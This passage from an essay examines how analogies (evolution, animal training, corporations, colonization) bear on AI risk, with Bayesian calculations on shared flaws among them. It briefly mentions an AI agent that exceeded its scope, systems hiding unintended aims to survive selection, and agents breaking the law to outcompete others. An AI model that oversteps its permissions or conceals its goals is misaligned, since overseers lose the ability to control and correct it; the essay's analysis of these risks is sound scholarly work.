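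The first of these gains may not be real. With 53 students in the first round and about 45 in the second, each percentage corresponds to roughly a dozen correct answers, so the difference could come from who was absent. The gain from pooling is larger, but there were only about eight groups, and one more wrong answer would have lowered the figure by at least 12 points. The groups also met a week after the first round and had internet access, so they had more time and information as well as more analogies.

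Litsiou and colleagues cite a more encouraging figure from Armstrong and Green, who devised the structured analogies method and found that it reduced forecasting errors by 40% on average across ten comparisons in three studies. Those comparisons used problems whose outcomes people could check, which no one can yet do for claims about AI systems that don't exist. The experiments therefore give only modest support to the idea that listing analogies carefully will make forecasts about advanced AI more accurate. The stronger reason to list them carefully is that leaving some out can skew the count, whether or not the cases closely resemble AI.

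Some questions about AI do have ordinary precedents. McKinsey Quarterly argues that even a groundbreaking invention belongs to some reference class, and gives the example of the music company EMI, which developed the CT scanner in the 1970s. The scanner was new, but companies had often entered unfamiliar markets against rivals with better sales networks. EMI tried to build everything itself, lost money and eventually left the business. Somebody picked EMI as an example because it failed, but the distinction between a new device and a familiar commercial problem is still useful. There are hundreds of precedents for whether companies will release a profitable product before they have tested it properly, but very few, all of them distant, for whether people can stay in control of something much more capable than themselves.

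### Calling an analogy the "outside view"

Forecasters often call the use of reference classes the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. The tests above give the outside view a good reputation, and people sometimes use the term to lend credibility to arguments that those tests don't support. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, warns that the phrase has come to cover far too much. He had been enthusiastic about the outside view after reading the research on forecasting, but then noticed people, including himself, applying the term to all kinds of reasoning.

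Someone told Kokotajlo that we have to rely on the outside view to understand AGI takeoff, the point at which AI far outstrips people, because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study. The LessWrong Wiki records a similar point from Yudkowsky, that the experiments supporting the outside view used new cases very similar to the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping is to last year's. The internet is not much like agriculture.

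Kokotajlo recommends replacing the phrase "outside view" with the name of the method actually used, such as reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, analogy or a wild guess. Someone who says the outside view suggests that people will keep control of AI, because they have kept control of corporations, would then have to say that she is arguing by analogy. Her listeners would know to ask what other cases she considered.

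## Finding errors that the analogies have in common

We can find out whether several analogies share an error by supposing that their common conclusion is false and asking why each one points to it anyway. If the same reason explains this for several of the analogies, they share an error.

Analogies can share an error for at least four reasons. All the cases compared to AI may differ from it in the same way, or two of them may include some of the same events. One person's theory may have shaped how every case is described. Or people in one case may have copied people in another, which makes the two cases less independent than they look.

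### Creatures that evolved

The Brelands' pigs, the conquistadors and the directors of the East India Company all descended from animals that competed for food and mates. If AI systems lack the drives that this competition produced, all four analogies could exaggerate the danger for the same reason.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces those drives to living things' need to stay alive. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, but a river has no means of keeping itself from running dry. Natural selection eliminated animals that neglected their own survival and favored those that took resources before their rivals could. AI systems have no such history. If the power fails at a data center, the system running there stops without trying to restore it. People keep the systems they find useful, so Heylighen expects AI to err toward flattery and submission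 rather than domination.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who controls reproduction. Dogs also faced harsh selection, but people controlled it. Owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek as a result. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release, and they will presumably try to discard any that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that the resulting systems will be safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

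This flaw damages some of the analogies more than others. Cortés's story depends heavily on inherited drives, since he would hardly have marched on Tenochtitlan without ambition. The pigs' rooting was also an inherited way of getting food. A company's pursuit of revenue depends on such drives much less, because even a firm full of unambitious people has to pay its bills. The flaw does the least damage to the evolution analogy when it is used as an argument about unintended goals, because a love of music illustrates such goals as well as greed does.

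Evolution also gave animals traits that make them easier to live with. People love their children and return favors, and a dog grows attached to its owner. An AI system that doesn't inherit a hunger for power doesn't inherit sympathy either. The same difference could therefore make the analogies too alarming about power-seeking and too reassuring about sympathy.

AI systems may also acquire human drives from the text they learn from. Heylighen says they absorb human values that way, which he finds reassuring. But people have also written a great deal about ambition and revenge, and a system could pick those up too.

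Instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, doesn't depend on evolved drives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich set the argument aside, while Heylighen rejects it. He says no computer could work through all the possibilities relevant to a real-world goal, so a machine that relentlessly maximizes one quantity can't exist. But an agent doesn't have to maximize anything to notice that something is blocking its task. The AI agent in the Hugging Face incident decided to exceed its scope without an evolved drive to do so.

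### Selection among AI systems

AI systems might also undergo natural selection, which would make them more like the sources. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for this in 2023, and Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper partly in response. The biologist Richard Lewontin had reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce better because of their differences, and offspring inherit those differences. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems vary, some spread more widely than others, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in new systems.

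Hendrycks expects competition to favor ruthless systems. An AI agent that breaks the law whenever it can get away with it has more options than one that never does. A company that uses the lawbreaking agent may therefore outcompete a more scrupulous rival, even if nobody intended the agent to break the law.

Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Breeding spaniels also meets Lewontin's conditions, so the conditions alone can't imply selfishness. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors, usually produces selfishness. AI development also differs from blind selection in that engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, borrow ideas from rival systems, and sometimes start again with a new design.

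A clever system might act meekly to survive the selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already need to have selfish aims, so the deception can't explain where those aims came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but training might still produce an unintended aim in some other way, and the system might then hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument doesn't rule this out.

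The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that evolve. Boudry responded in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Both sides distinguish evolution under human control, as in breeding, from evolution where nobody controls which systems reproduce. They agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how soon it could happen. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI agents may soon lead to systems that meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution, whereas Boudry considers this further off. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the principle that people should not wait for scientific certainty before taking precautions against serious or irreversible damage.

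*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents evolved under market-like selection and developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. These were correlated traits, which change together because they have a common basis, as breathing trouble came with flat faces in pugs. The researchers deliberately created the conditions for selection, so their result shows that selection among AI agents can have this effect, not that real markets are already producing it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that even when AI systems design their own successors, people will at first decide which of them get computing power.

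This dispute affects all the analogies that depend on evolved drives. They all become more relevant if AI systems come under blind selection, and less relevant if developers keep control of which systems spread. Someone who doesn't know which will happen therefore can't treat these analogies as independent.

### The same events under two headings

Chartered companies did much of the colonizing, so the corporation and colonization analogies draw partly on the same events. Both seemed to support the claim that a more capable party can take control from a less capable one, but the support from corporations came from the East India Company's rule in India. The company's rise is one piece of evidence, whichever analogy we count it under. Colonization has other examples in Cortés and Pizarro, so both analogies still support the claim if we count the company as a corporation. If we count it as a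 colonizer, we need a different example before we can say that corporations support the claim.

Evolution and animal training overlap as well. Natural selection gave pigs their urge to root, so evolution partly explains the pigs' failure to save coins. Breeding is a kind of selection, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with it to prepare readers for selection in nature. Heylighen, following Skinner, also describes learning by reward as selection, in which successful responses recur and unsuccessful ones die out. Boudry and Friederich point out that markets involve selection too, because products vary, descend from earlier products and sell unequally.

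Analogies can share a mechanism without sharing events. If the mechanism in a bridging principle is selecting things by their results, we should expect to find it in both evolution and animal training, so finding it in both is no reason to discount either. It would be an error to count the same event twice, or to assume that a mechanism found in all the sources must work the same way in AI.

### One theory for every case

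In the 1970s biologists had a dozen mathematical models of group selection, the process by which evolution favors traits because they help a group do better than other groups. Nearly all the models implied that group selection could matter only in rare circumstances. The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in his laboratory and found it strong enough to overpower selection among individuals.

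Wade reexamined the twelve models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five. Wimsatt, who presents the episode as a case of pseudo-robustness, says all five assumptions were biologically unrealistic and each made group selection look weaker than it was. For example, groups in the models could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction usually matter far more. Another assumption in effect blended the groups' traits in each generation, which removes the differences that selection depends on.

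The modelers included both supporters and skeptics of group selection, so they can't all have been trying to discredit it. Wimsatt blames biologists' habit of explaining wholes by their parts and picturing a group as a mere collection of individuals. The models differed in many other ways, so someone who counted the differences would have thought the models were independent.

People who compare AI with many things may similarly describe them all in the same terms. A writer who thinks in terms of optimizers will say that evolution optimizes for offspring, a company for revenue and a pig for food. Described this way, the cases look alike before anyone has checked whether the same thing went wrong in each. Boudry and Friederich show how far this can go with the example of cocker spaniels, whose genes could be said to cleverly manipulate breeders by giving the dogs floppy ears that people can't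 resist. This is not strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to the plain explanation that people like floppy ears, and a theory that allows such descriptions can be used to find scheming everywhere.

People who are less worried about AI can make the same mistake. Heylighen describes both consumer demand and machine learning as processes that select AI for usefulness. These look like two separate reasons to expect AI to be harmless, but both descriptions come from the same theory.

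One precaution is to rely on accounts by people who had no stake in the debate about AI. The Brelands wrote about their pigs in 1961 for other psychologists, so the current debate can't have influenced what they reported. Another is to retell each case without the theory's terms. "An optimizer pursuing the wrong target" could describe both pigs that pushed coins around with their snouts until they were going hungry and a car company that left out seat belts to save money, but only the pigs' story is about training that went wrong.

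### Galton's problem

At a meeting in London in 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of some 350 peoples. He had found that certain customs went together more often than chance would explain, and took this as evidence that they were causally connected. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how far the peoples' customs were independent. If some peoples had taken their customs from a common source, Tylor was counting copies of one case as several. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

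The conquests raise the same problem. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, and Cortés's success had given him a model to follow. The two victories are therefore weaker evidence that small forces readily conquer empires than two independent victories would be. But copying can make a comparison more informative. Hernando de Soto used much the same method in North America as Pizarro had in Peru, so his failure is better evidence about the societies he attacked than the failure of someone with a new plan would be.

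Biologists deal with a related problem when they compare species. Two kinds of bat inherited their wings from one ancestor, so they count as a single origin of flight. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which is better evidence that wings are an adaptation for flying. The philosopher Adrian Currie has defended this use of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. But the two cases are only partly independent, since the wings of both birds and bats evolved from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor.

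Archaeologists who interpret ancient remains by comparing them with living societies can't always find societies with separate origins. The philosopher Alison Wylie has argued that they can strengthen such comparisons by studying more living societies to learn why one feature goes with another, and by looking for further traces of that connection in the remains. For AI, the second approach means examining AI systems, which can help even when all the historical cases are related.

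### How many climate models there really are

Climate scientists have probably done the most to measure this kind of dependence. They use dozens of models to project warming, but the teams that build the models read the same papers and sometimes reuse each other's code. A result common to the models might therefore reflect only a shared error, as climate scientists explain on the blog RealClimate (2018).

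One approach is to trace where climate models came from. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson reconstructed the family tree of 167 models in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023) and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often gave similar results. They propose weighting models by family, so that a large family doesn't dominate an average just because many teams copied its code. Someone comparing AI with past conquests could likewise give a single combined weight to Spanish expeditions that used the same method.

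Another approach is to compare the models' errors. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) checked how well 24 models reproduced the climate of 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as precipitation and cloud cover, and many of the maps looked alike. For precipitation, the correlation between a model's errors and the average pattern of errors ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical, where 1 would be a perfect match.

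Pennell and Reichler then estimated how many independent models would contain as much information as these 24. The answer would be 24 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

| What they compared | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| Errors that remained after removing the pattern common to all the models | About 7.5 or 9, depending on the method |
| All errors, including the common pattern | 3 to 4, by one of the methods |

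They estimated that another model of the same kind would add only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent. Some of the similarity came from pairs of models built at the same center or with shared code, but much of it came from separate teams making similar choices about how to represent the climate. A family tree of the analogies could likewise miss shared errors, because two writers can make the same assumption without copying each other.

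Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that climate models should agree about any process that observations have settled. Agreement is suspect where the observations allow several choices and every team has made the same one. They also mention a finding that picking the best-performing models without considering how dependent they are on one another can give a worse average than picking at random. Choosing the four most apt analogies for AI could backfire in the same way if they all seem apt for the same reason.

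Dependent models can still be useful together. RealClimate notes that the average of all the climate models generally matches observations better than any single model. Climate scientists can find their models' errors by comparing the results with measured temperatures and rainfall, but people who use analogies for future AI must mostly find shared errors by reasoning about how each analogy could fail.

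### Whether the arguments fail in different ways

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question. His opinions kept changing because a single new fact could undermine the argument he was relying on, so he came to prefer using many weak arguments.

Sinick's example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. He gives six reasons to believe it, each with an obvious reply. Graduates in these subjects earn more, but they may have been more able to begin with. Many well-paid jobs require quantitative skills, but high-school mathematics may be enough for them. If each of the six arguments had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would be 1.6%. Sinick did not think the failures were fully independent,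 and he was about 90% confident in the claim.

He also described a case in which this reasoning goes wrong. An investor is considering a startup. The industry is growing, her colleagues recommend investing in it, the business plan looks good to her, and impressive people are joining the company. She seems to have four reasons to invest, but a single bubble could be driving the growth, misleading her colleagues, biasing her opinion of the plan and attracting the staff. If there is a 50% chance of such a bubble, there is at least a 50% chance that all four reasons are worthless.

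Sinick's test is to examine each argument closely and ask how it would fail. Arguments that would fail in different ways are probably close to independent, but several that would all fail in the same way are worth little more than one. He also recommended asking people on the other side for their weak arguments.

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended a related approach. Sequence thinking builds one model of a problem and accepts whatever follows from it. Cluster thinking considers the problem from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can affect the decision. If a speculative argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if it implied a factor of 10.

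This limit protects well against a single bad argument with an extreme conclusion, but less well against a shared error, because four perspectives can all make the same mistake even if each has limited weight. Karnofsky partly addresses this by advising people to ask whether arguments with "substantially different mental models" reach the same conclusion. He also values sequence thinking because it makes assumptions explicit. Sinick's test requires this explicitness, because nobody can see how an argument would fail until someone has set out its steps.

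The AI analogies have different flaws, but they may also share one. The evolution analogy may mislead because modern people grew up in conditions their ancestors never knew, and the conquest of Mexico may mislead because epidemics and local allies contributed so much to the Spanish victory. Neither flaw can explain why the two analogies agree, but humans' evolved drives could distort both.

### A table of flaws

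Listing the flaws in a table makes it easier to see which ones are shared. The table should also record the direction in which each flaw biases the conclusion. The five assumptions in the group-selection models did so much damage because their biases all ran in the same direction. Below, "too alarming" means a flaw makes the source suggest more danger from AI than it should, and "too reassuring" means the opposite. A dash means the flaw has little or no effect on that analogy.

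| Flaw | Evolution | Animal training | Corporations | Colonization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The creatures involved inherited drives to survive and compete. | Too alarming about power, less so about unintended goals | Too alarming | Slightly too alarming | Much too alarming |
| They also inherited sympathy or attachment to others. | Too reassuring | Too reassuring, especially about dogs | Too reassuring | Slightly too reassuring |
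| Nobody could directly change what they wanted. | Too alarming | Too alarming | Slightly too alarming | Too alarming |
| They were never far more intelligent than people. | — | Too reassuring | Too reassuring | Too reassuring |
| Modern people grew up in new conditions. | Too alarming | — | — | — |
| Employees could refuse orders. | — | — | Too reassuring | — |
| Epidemics and local allies weakened the defenders. | — | — | — | Too alarming |

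The last three flaws each affect a single analogy, so none of them can explain why several analogies lead to the same warning. Only a shared flaw that makes the sources too alarming could do that. The two candidates are the inherited drives and the fact that nobody could directly change what the creatures wanted. The shared flaws that make the sources too reassuring don't weaken the warning, but they do weaken any claim that dogs and companies prove people will stay in control.

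Equal numbers of flaws in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel, since one may matter far more than another. Some entries would also change if the table were about one narrow claim instead of danger in general. The difference in how directly people can change what an agent wants is probably the best one to investigate first, because developers can already test whether further training removes an unwanted tendency from an AI system or only hides it.

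## Calculating how much several analogies can support a conclusion

The short calculations below show how much a shared flaw reduces the support that agreeing analogies give a conclusion. Most of the inputs are invented because nobody can measure the real values for AI. The results are still useful because the general pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. For example, if a shared flaw is at all likely, a tenth analogy that agrees with the other nine can make their conclusion less credible.

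### Four independent analogies

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Four analogies support the claim. Each had an 80% chance of supporting it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are conditionally independent, her new odds are

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4.

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. In general, n independent analogies, each with a ratio of L, multiply the odds by Lⁿ.

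Under this rule, enough analogies could bring her arbitrarily close to certainty. Ten such analogies would bring her to 99.6%, and nobody should be that sure about AI because of ten comparisons with dogs, companies and empires. A ratio of 2 is modest for a single analogy, so the mistake is assuming that the tenth is as informative as the first.

### Allowing for a shared flaw

Let f be the probability that the analogies share a flaw that makes all of them support the claim whether or not it is true. If they don't share one, they are independent, and each supports the claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. All n analogies can then agree either because of the flaw or without it, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is

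[f + (1 − f)pⁿ] / [f + (1 − f)qⁿ].

With p = 0.8, q = 0.4, four analogies and a 10% chance of a shared flaw, this is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4096) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0256) ≈ 3.8.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Likelihood ratio of four that agree | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 1% | 11.8 | 75% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 49% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 32% |

A 10% chance of a flaw weakens the evidence so much because four sound analogies would all support a false claim only about 2.6% of the time. If the claim is false, a flaw is therefore the most likely reason that all four support it. If the chance of a flaw is 30%, the four together provide slightly less support than one analogy that is known to be sound.

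Adding analogies helps only up to a point. The next table keeps the chance of a flaw at 10%.

| Analogies, all in agreement | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 49% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22% |

When all the analogies agree, their support for the claim peaks at four analogies and then declines. Sound analogies sometimes support the wrong conclusion, so even if the claim is true, ten of them would all support it only 11% of the time, while ten that share a flaw always would. Unanimous agreement is therefore evidence of a shared flaw, and the reader's probability of one rises from 10% to 52% after four analogies agree, and to 84% after ten.

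If sound analogies always supported a true claim (p = 1), the ratio would level off at 1/f, which is 10 in this example, instead of declining.

A dissenting analogy can make the whole set more convincing. Suppose four of five analogies support the claim and one opposes it. The flaw would have made all five agree, so the reader can rule it out, and the ratio is

2⁴ × (0.2/0.6) ≈ 5.3.

That is higher than the 3.6 for five analogies that all agree, and it raises her probability to 57%. In practice, a flaw might make analogies more likely to support a conclusion without guaranteeing that they do. One analogy that doesn't support the conclusion would then make the flaw less likely but wouldn't rule it out. It also counts as evidence against the flaw only if the flaw would have affected it.

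### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same rise and fall in several other settings. In one hypothetical example, a Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops in either country that added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time.

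The first five positive results raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. Further positives increasingly suggest that the pot came from one of the unusual workshops, which could be in either country. After twenty positives in a row, the probability of a British origin is down to about 62%, and it continues to fall toward 50%.

Police line-ups work in a similar way. Gunn and colleagues estimate from an experiment on eyewitnesses that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because only the suspect matches the description, and that 90% of witnesses to a biased line-up choose the suspect. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence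 than three.

Ancient Jewish law had a rule that fits this result. In ordinary capital cases, the defendant went free if all 23 judges of the court, the Sanhedrin, voted to convict. The Talmud's explanation was that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Gunn and colleagues calculate that refusing unanimous convictions would have made false convictions considerably rarer, though they note that the judges talked to each other and so weren't independent.

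In the paper's last example, confidence levels off instead of declining as evidence accumulates. Encryption software often needs large prime numbers, and it checks each candidate with a test that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. Sixty-four rounds should reduce the chance of accepting a non-prime to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray could change one bit of the program and make it accept every number. The chance of this after a month in ordinary memory is about 2.6 in 10 trillion, more than a trillion trillion times the intended risk, and further rounds can't reduce it. A real prime always passes, so a long run of passes isn't suspicious, but more passes eventually stop adding confidence.

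The AI analogies are much more like the line-ups than the prime number tests, because even a sound analogy can support a false conclusion. The analogies are also far more likely to share a flaw, such as inherited drives, than a cosmic ray is to cause an error in a prime number test.

### The ceiling set by a bridging principle

Past cases can support a conclusion about AI only through a bridging principle, which limits their support even if the cases share no flaw. Philosophers have worked out this limit for an unusual set of experiments on black holes.

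In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off heat radiation, but it would be far too faint to detect against the background radiation that fills the universe. In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in a moving fluid. If water drained from a bathtub faster than sound travels through it, no sound from below the drain could escape upward, much as no light escapes from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, and its equations have the same form as those for a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the sound version of Hawking's radiation in an extremely cold gas.

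In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) ask whether such a result makes it more likely that real black holes radiate. They connect four statements:

| Statement | In the black hole case | In an argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| X | Physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. | The bridging principle is true. |
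| M | Hawking's model describes black holes well enough. | The claim about AI is true. |
| A | The matching model describes the fluid well enough. | The principle's account of a past case is right. |
| E | An experimenter detects the radiation in the fluid. | The past case turned out as the principle predicts. |

X is in doubt because Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that known physics probably no longer applies. The fluid calculation has a similar problem, since it includes sound waves shorter than the gaps between molecules. If the radiation appears in the fluid anyway, that is a reason to think the problem doesn't matter in general.

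In the network, X affects both M and A, and A affects E, but nothing connects A and M directly. Detecting the radiation makes A more likely, which makes X more likely, which makes M more likely. Without X, the experiment would be irrelevant to black holes, even though the equations match.

However many experiments succeed, the most they can do is make X certain, and the probability of M would then be P(M | X). Before any experiments, it was

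P(M) = P(X) × P(M | X) + P(not X) × P(M | not X).

Subtracting this from P(M | X) gives the largest possible increase:

P(not X) × [P(M | X) − P(M | not X)].

Suppose a reader gives a bridging principle a probability of 50%. She thinks the claim about AI has a 70% chance of being true if the principle holds and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Her probability for the claim then starts at 50%, and evidence for the principle can raise it by at most 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 percentage points. The next table shows how quickly she would approach this limit if each past case were independent evidence for the principle with a likelihood ratio of 2.

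| Past cases | Probability of the principle | Probability of the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 66% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | just under 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

Raising a probability from 50% to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Any number of flawless analogies would therefore support this claim only slightly more than one piece of direct evidence with a ratio of 2. Using their own inputs, Dardashti and colleagues find that three or four successful experiments can provide nearly all the available support if the probability of X starts above 50%. They conclude that even a very wide range of fluid experiments would not settle whether black holes radiate.

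Research on AI itself can raise the ceiling. If it showed that training contains the mechanism that the principle describes, the reader might raise P(M | X) from 0.7 to 0.9, and the ceiling would rise to 90%. Another historical case can't do this, because it is evidence only about the principle.

A shared flaw and the ceiling can both limit how much the analogies support a conclusion. With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the combined likelihood ratio from four cases that agree falls from 16 to 3.8. The probability of the principle then reaches only 79%, and the probability of the claim about AI only 62%.

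Dardashti and colleagues also prove that, other things being equal, we learn less about black holes from a fluid experiment when we are already confident in the model of the fluid, because the experiment's success is less surprising. They therefore expect to learn more from superfluid helium, whose basic physics is less certain than that of the gas Steinhauer used. Similarly, someone testing a principle about AI against past cases should prefer cases whose outcomes she couldn't have predicted without the principle.

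### How many independent estimates a group is worth

A different formula applies when each source gives a numerical estimate. If n people's estimates are unbiased, Page's formula for the error of their average becomes σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, where σ² is the variance of each person's errors and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. Independent errors would make it σ²/n, so the group is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent estimators,

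n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This equivalent number comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however large the group is. If ρ is 0.4, four people are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of people is worth more than 2.5.

Experts' judgments can be highly correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations were higher in some other studies, from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. If the *Time* staff's errors were as correlated as their forecasts, all thirteen would be worth only 1.6 independent forecasters. Their errors may have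 been less correlated than their forecasts, since forecasts that are close to the truth also resemble each other.

Choosing the best individual judges can therefore produce a worse group. Broomell and Budescu give an earlier formula by Robin Hogarth for how well the average of n judges correlates with the truth:

√n × v / √[1 + (n − 1)r].

The average correlation between a judge and the truth is v, and the average correlation between two judges is r. Four judges with v = 0.5 and r = 0.6 as a group correlate at about 0.60 with the truth. Four weaker judges with v = 0.4 and r = 0.1 do better, at about 0.70.

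Four numerical estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, but this calculation doesn't apply directly to analogies such as the fall of Tenochtitlan, because they aren't numerical estimates. People could use it if they forecast a number from each analogy, such as how many AI systems out of a hundred will keep an unintended goal. They would also need past forecasts with known outcomes to measure the correlation between errors.

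The formula also assumes that the correlation is known. Under the formula, adding an estimate never makes the group less accurate. But when nobody knows whether the sources share a flaw, more agreement among them can weaken the case for a conclusion.

### When repeated evidence is better than varied evidence

Most people would rather have two positive results from different instruments than two from the same one. Philosophers call this the variety of evidence thesis. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the thesis sometimes fails. In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth.

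Suppose a cheap instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and that a randomizer gives a positive report 20% of the time. For two positive reports from one instrument, the likelihood ratio is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²) / (0.9 × 0.2²) ≈ 3.8.

For one positive report from each of two such instruments, it is

[(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2)]² ≈ 2.4.

Repeated evidence is better in this case because a randomizer rarely gives two positives in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is a good sign that it works. When the reports come from two instruments, each could easily be a fluke. If each instrument had a 50% chance of being reliable, varied evidence would be better, with a ratio of 36 compared with 26 for repeated evidence.

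The greater worry about a bad analogy is that it leans toward one conclusion, as a drug trial may when the drug's maker pays for it. It is seldom like a randomizer. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) models this kind of error. In the model, even a sound study makes random errors, while a biased one gives positive results too often but not always. An earlier model by François Claveau assumed that a biased source always reports a positive.

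Osimani and Landes find that whether different kinds of study are better evidence than repeats of one kind depends on the likelihood ratio of a positive result from each kind. Suppose a sound study is positive 80% of the time if a drug works and 5% if it doesn't, a ratio of 16. A biased study is positive 95% of the time if the drug works and 40% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 2.4. Different kinds of study are then better, however likely the bias is. Repeats would be better only if a positive result from the biased study were stronger evidence than one from the sound study. With these numbers, that would require the biased study's false positive rate to be below about 6%.

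Osimani and Landes conclude that varied evidence is better in most realistic cases, since a seriously biased study gives many false positives. This is another reason to collect analogies from people with different views.

### Whether old facts can count as new evidence

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on analogy, argues that an argument by analogy can't raise the probability of its conclusion, because the facts it relies on are usually well known already. He thinks a good analogy can at most justify giving a claim a starting probability that isn't negligible.

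Dardashti and colleagues reply that this objection doesn't apply to experiments on fluids, because experimenters learn something new by running them. That seems right, but most people who argue about AI use cases they already know about, such as the fall of Tenochtitlan five centuries ago. The reply helps them only when a case is new to the person considering it, as the Brelands' pigs are to most readers.

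When the cases are familiar, someone can still use the calculations to check whether her beliefs fit together, provided she doesn't count any evidence twice. The starting figure of 20% must be the probability she would give the claim without the analogies. If it already reflects her views on conquest, multiplying it by a ratio for conquest would count the same evidence again. People can't easily set aside what they know, so this figure will always be rough.

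### Whether the reasoning is circular

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) argues that the black hole calculation assumes what it is meant to show. Experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything the theory accurately describes will radiate, but they can't show whether the theory accurately describes real black holes, which is the open question. Connecting X to M in the network already assumes that black holes probably belong in the same class as the fluids. Crowther and colleagues find it absurd that more laboratory work could keep making us more confident about black holes without anyone observing one.

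For example, a functionalist might give a probability of 75% to the principle that anything organized in the right way is conscious, while a dualist might give it 1%. If every conscious human they observed raised both probabilities, watching ordinary people could make them both more confident that the whole population of China forms a single conscious mind. The dualist would object that ordinary people are no evidence about that.

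The dualist is right, but the calculation gives the same answer. Both philosophers expect humans to be conscious whether or not the principle is true, so observing another human has a likelihood ratio of 1. The example therefore shows that some observations don't test the principle, not that connecting a principle to an unobserved case is always a mistake.

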